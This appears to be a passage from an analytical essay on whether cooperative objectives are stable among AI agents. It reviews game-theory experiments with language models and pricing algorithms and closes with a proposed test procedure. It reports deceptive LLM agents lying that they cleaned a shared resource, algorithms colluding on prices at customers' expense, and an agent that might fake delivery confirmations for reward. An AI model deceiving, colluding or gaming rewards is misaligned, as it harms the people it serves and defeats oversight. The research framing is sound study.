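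People also follow the theory only loosely. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compares language models with people from an earlier experiment by Pedro Dal Bó. His participants cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of a second round, 27 per cent when each round had a 50 per cent chance of leading to another, and 38 per cent when that chance was 75 per cent. When they knew there would be exactly four rounds, the average length of the 75 per cent games, they cooperated 21 per cent of the time. The prospect of future rounds made people cooperate more, as the theory predicts, but the theory also predicts no cooperation in the four-round game.

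Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested whole strategies instead of single moves. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated dilemma, then turned them into programs. In each simulation, 12 agents reproduced according to their scores until one attitude had taken over. The study used three prompt styles and ran 500 simulations per condition.

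How often aggression won depended heavily on the starting mix of agents and the error rate. With four agents of each attitude at the start, it won between 2 and 27 per cent of the time, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33 per cent expected by luck. With eight aggressive agents out of 12, it won between 12 and 65 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent expected by luck. When each move also had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, this rose to between 52 and 77 per cent. For one set of strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggression won 2, 12 and 60 per cent of the time in these three conditions.

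Prompting the models to criticise and improve their own strategies narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs in all four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised aggression's success rate from 12 to 59 per cent when the population started with an aggressive majority. This fits poorly with the view that better reasoning leads to cooperation, because the self-criticism mostly helped aggressive strategies catch up with cooperative ones.

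No new strategies can appear in these simulations, which stop when one attitude takes over. They therefore can't show the repeated rise and collapse of cooperation that García and van Veelen found when strategies could mutate.

### When changing the units changes behaviour

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the players' best responses or the game's equilibria. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models' behavior also stays the same. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties. The prompt announced the number of rounds, so in every equilibrium both players defect throughout. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and collected 200,000 decisions from five models in five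 languages.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five models cooperated far more than the theory predicts, and the scale affected each of them. Their cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average changed by only 15 percentage points, while Grok's rate changed by 64.

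The prompt also described each agent as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated *more* when described as selfish. At larger scales, this effect reversed for Claude and Gemini but persisted for Qwen and Grok.

The theory predicts no change only if the penalties are all the agent cares about. A model might also value cooperation for its own sake, like the player who got a bonus of m for keeping a personal norm. In this game, defecting saves a player at most 4 penalty points at the original scale and 4,000 at the largest. A fixed bonus would therefore matter less as the penalties grew, and cooperation should fall. Qwen's cooperation fell slightly, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated much more at larger scales than at the smallest ones, so a fixed bonus can't explain their behaviour. Those two models may handle fractions differently from whole numbers,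 though Han and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause.

If you estimate payoffs from the choices some of these models make with penalties of 0.06 and 0.1, the estimate might not predict their choices with penalties of 6 and 10, even though the game is the same.

### Competing objectives in different games

Other experiments address reading (b) of the original claim by giving copies of a model different objectives to see which would spread. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi-K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code before choosing a move. One version of the model aimed to maximise its payoff, a second to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a third to use deception where it helped. Each pairing had ten runs, with ten chances to write a program in each run.

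Agents with the three objectives played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and a player who takes the other's coin earns 1 point while its owner loses 2. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured the average payoffs between the three types and put them into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations ended up cooperative or deceptive, depending on the starting mix. The model and its instructions were the same in both games, so neither result shows which objective is stable in general.

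A small change to a game can also change which type of agent is stable. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B agents neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. In the repeated dilemma without messages, the neutral type could resist invasion in 86 per cent of 2,000 resamplings of the data. When the agents could send each other one sentence per round, populations tended towards the benevolent type, which was stable in 70 per cent of resamplings. Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Their partners stopped cooperating with them, and the deceptive type died out.

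Messages had the opposite effect in a game where four agents shared a resource that some of them had to keep clean. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the earnings of each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent falsely told the others it was cleaning. Cooperation was vulnerable because they couldn't shut it out of the harvest or otherwise retaliate, a problem humans would also face with a very capable AI.

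### Average play and actual play

Behaviour can also match an equilibrium on average without settling there. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, found this in the laboratory. Participants in groups of eight played against their group's current mix of choices, while a coloured heat map showed which choices would earn the most at that moment. When they could adjust continuously but only slowly, the group's mix of choices moved in clear cycles, in the direction and at the speed that standard learning models predict. In control sessions where everyone chose simultaneously in separate rounds, the researchers measured weak cycles or none.

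Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium would have passed a test that compared only averages. Cason and colleagues found that another prediction, the average over the cycle produced by learning, captured some patterns that the equilibrium missed.

A player's average choices also don't show whether an opponent could exploit that player. Zheng and colleagues had six language models play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the two players' payoffs always add up to 4. The equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent.

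One opponent was a simple program that repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. People noticed the pattern and won about 6 more rounds than they lost. The models lost about 6 more than they won, and DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason step by step, lost about 20 more. The models would have done better by ignoring the program's moves and choosing at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

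### Pricing algorithms

Firms already let algorithms compete over prices. In standard models, the equilibrium is a competitive price when firms set prices only once, but high prices can also be an equilibrium when firms set prices repeatedly and can punish anyone who undercuts the others.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that has no general guarantee of converging when other players are learning too. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They sustained these prices by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. The result held when costs or demand differed between firms, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

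So learning algorithms can find a cooperative equilibrium by themselves, which gives some support to the expectation that AI systems will cooperate. But the customers aren't players in this game, and they pay higher prices because the algorithms cooperate. A population of AI systems could likewise follow something close to the golden rule among themselves at the expense of humans.

A 2024 study by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues also gives some evidence from real markets. It covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred its use from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Among stations that adopted it, profit margins rose at those with nearby competitors but not at those without any. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it.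 If the software had only predicted demand better, isolated stations should have gained as well. But the researchers couldn't observe the algorithms' strategies, so the study doesn't show whether the algorithms punished price cuts.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents based on GPT-4 also settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the agents' instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, affected how high those prices were.

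### A test procedure

Together, these experiments suggest how to test a claim that some objective or behaviour is stable.

The prediction should be stated in advance, and it should name the players, the payoffs, the test of stability and a result that would count against the claim. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round is a poor test, because the theory allows both cooperation and defection. A 75 per cent chance makes a better test. If the prediction succeeds there, the assumed payoffs and reasoning are good enough for that game. If it fails, the theorem is still true, but the agents don't meet at least one of its assumptions.

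**Tests should start from several population mixes.** If the claim is only that cooperation will last, it is enough to show that cooperation survives when most agents already cooperate. A claim that cooperation will emerge also requires showing that it develops from the mixes likely in practice, which may include a population of defectors. If cooperation survives in a cooperative majority but doesn't develop from those other mixes, it is locally stable, and somebody would have to establish it deliberately.

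**The test should include rivals and combinations of them.** Testing enforcers against selfish farms alone would not show that altruists can let the selfish farms in. The rivals should also include mimics, which signal the objective without holding it. Passing the test shows only that the objective resists the rivals included. If a rival does invade, the designer knows which one and can try to guard against it, as with the pragmatic enforcers.

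Varying the payoffs and the memory can help show what drives the agents' behaviour. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten should leave behaviour unchanged. If behaviour changes, the agents are responding to something outside the payoff table. If payoffs drive behaviour, changing which action has the highest payoff should change what the agents do.

Taking away agents' memory helps show whether their cooperation depends on incentives. If agents can't see or remember what their partners did, nobody can retaliate, and defection becomes the only equilibrium. Agents that stop cooperating at that point were probably responding to the threat of retaliation, while those that continue have some other reason, perhaps a moral preference or a habit from training. Their continued cooperation may be welcome, but the equilibrium proof doesn't explain it, and it can leave them worse off, as it did GPT-4o mini.

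**The test should be long and repeated many times.** Suppose ten farms are all norm enforcers that share half, and one farm dies each round. If each farm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutating in each round, a selfish mutant appears about once every 100 rounds and has a 2.6 per cent chance of taking over. The average wait for a collapse is about 3,800 rounds. A test of 100 rounds would therefore find no collapse about 97 per cent of the time, even though selfish farms will dominate the population almost all the time in the long run.

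The number of runs matters for the same reason. If none of ten runs ends in collapse, the true chance of collapse per run could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a collapse. The test should also record the whole path of each run, because an average can hide cycles. It should include a control without selection, because constant rewriting can degrade an objective by itself.

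**The comparison should include situations where different objectives call for different behaviour.** For example, the delivery program that earned its reward from confirmations could get a chance to send the confirmations itself. If it still delivers the parcels, that is evidence that it aims at deliveries, unless it recognises the situation as a test.
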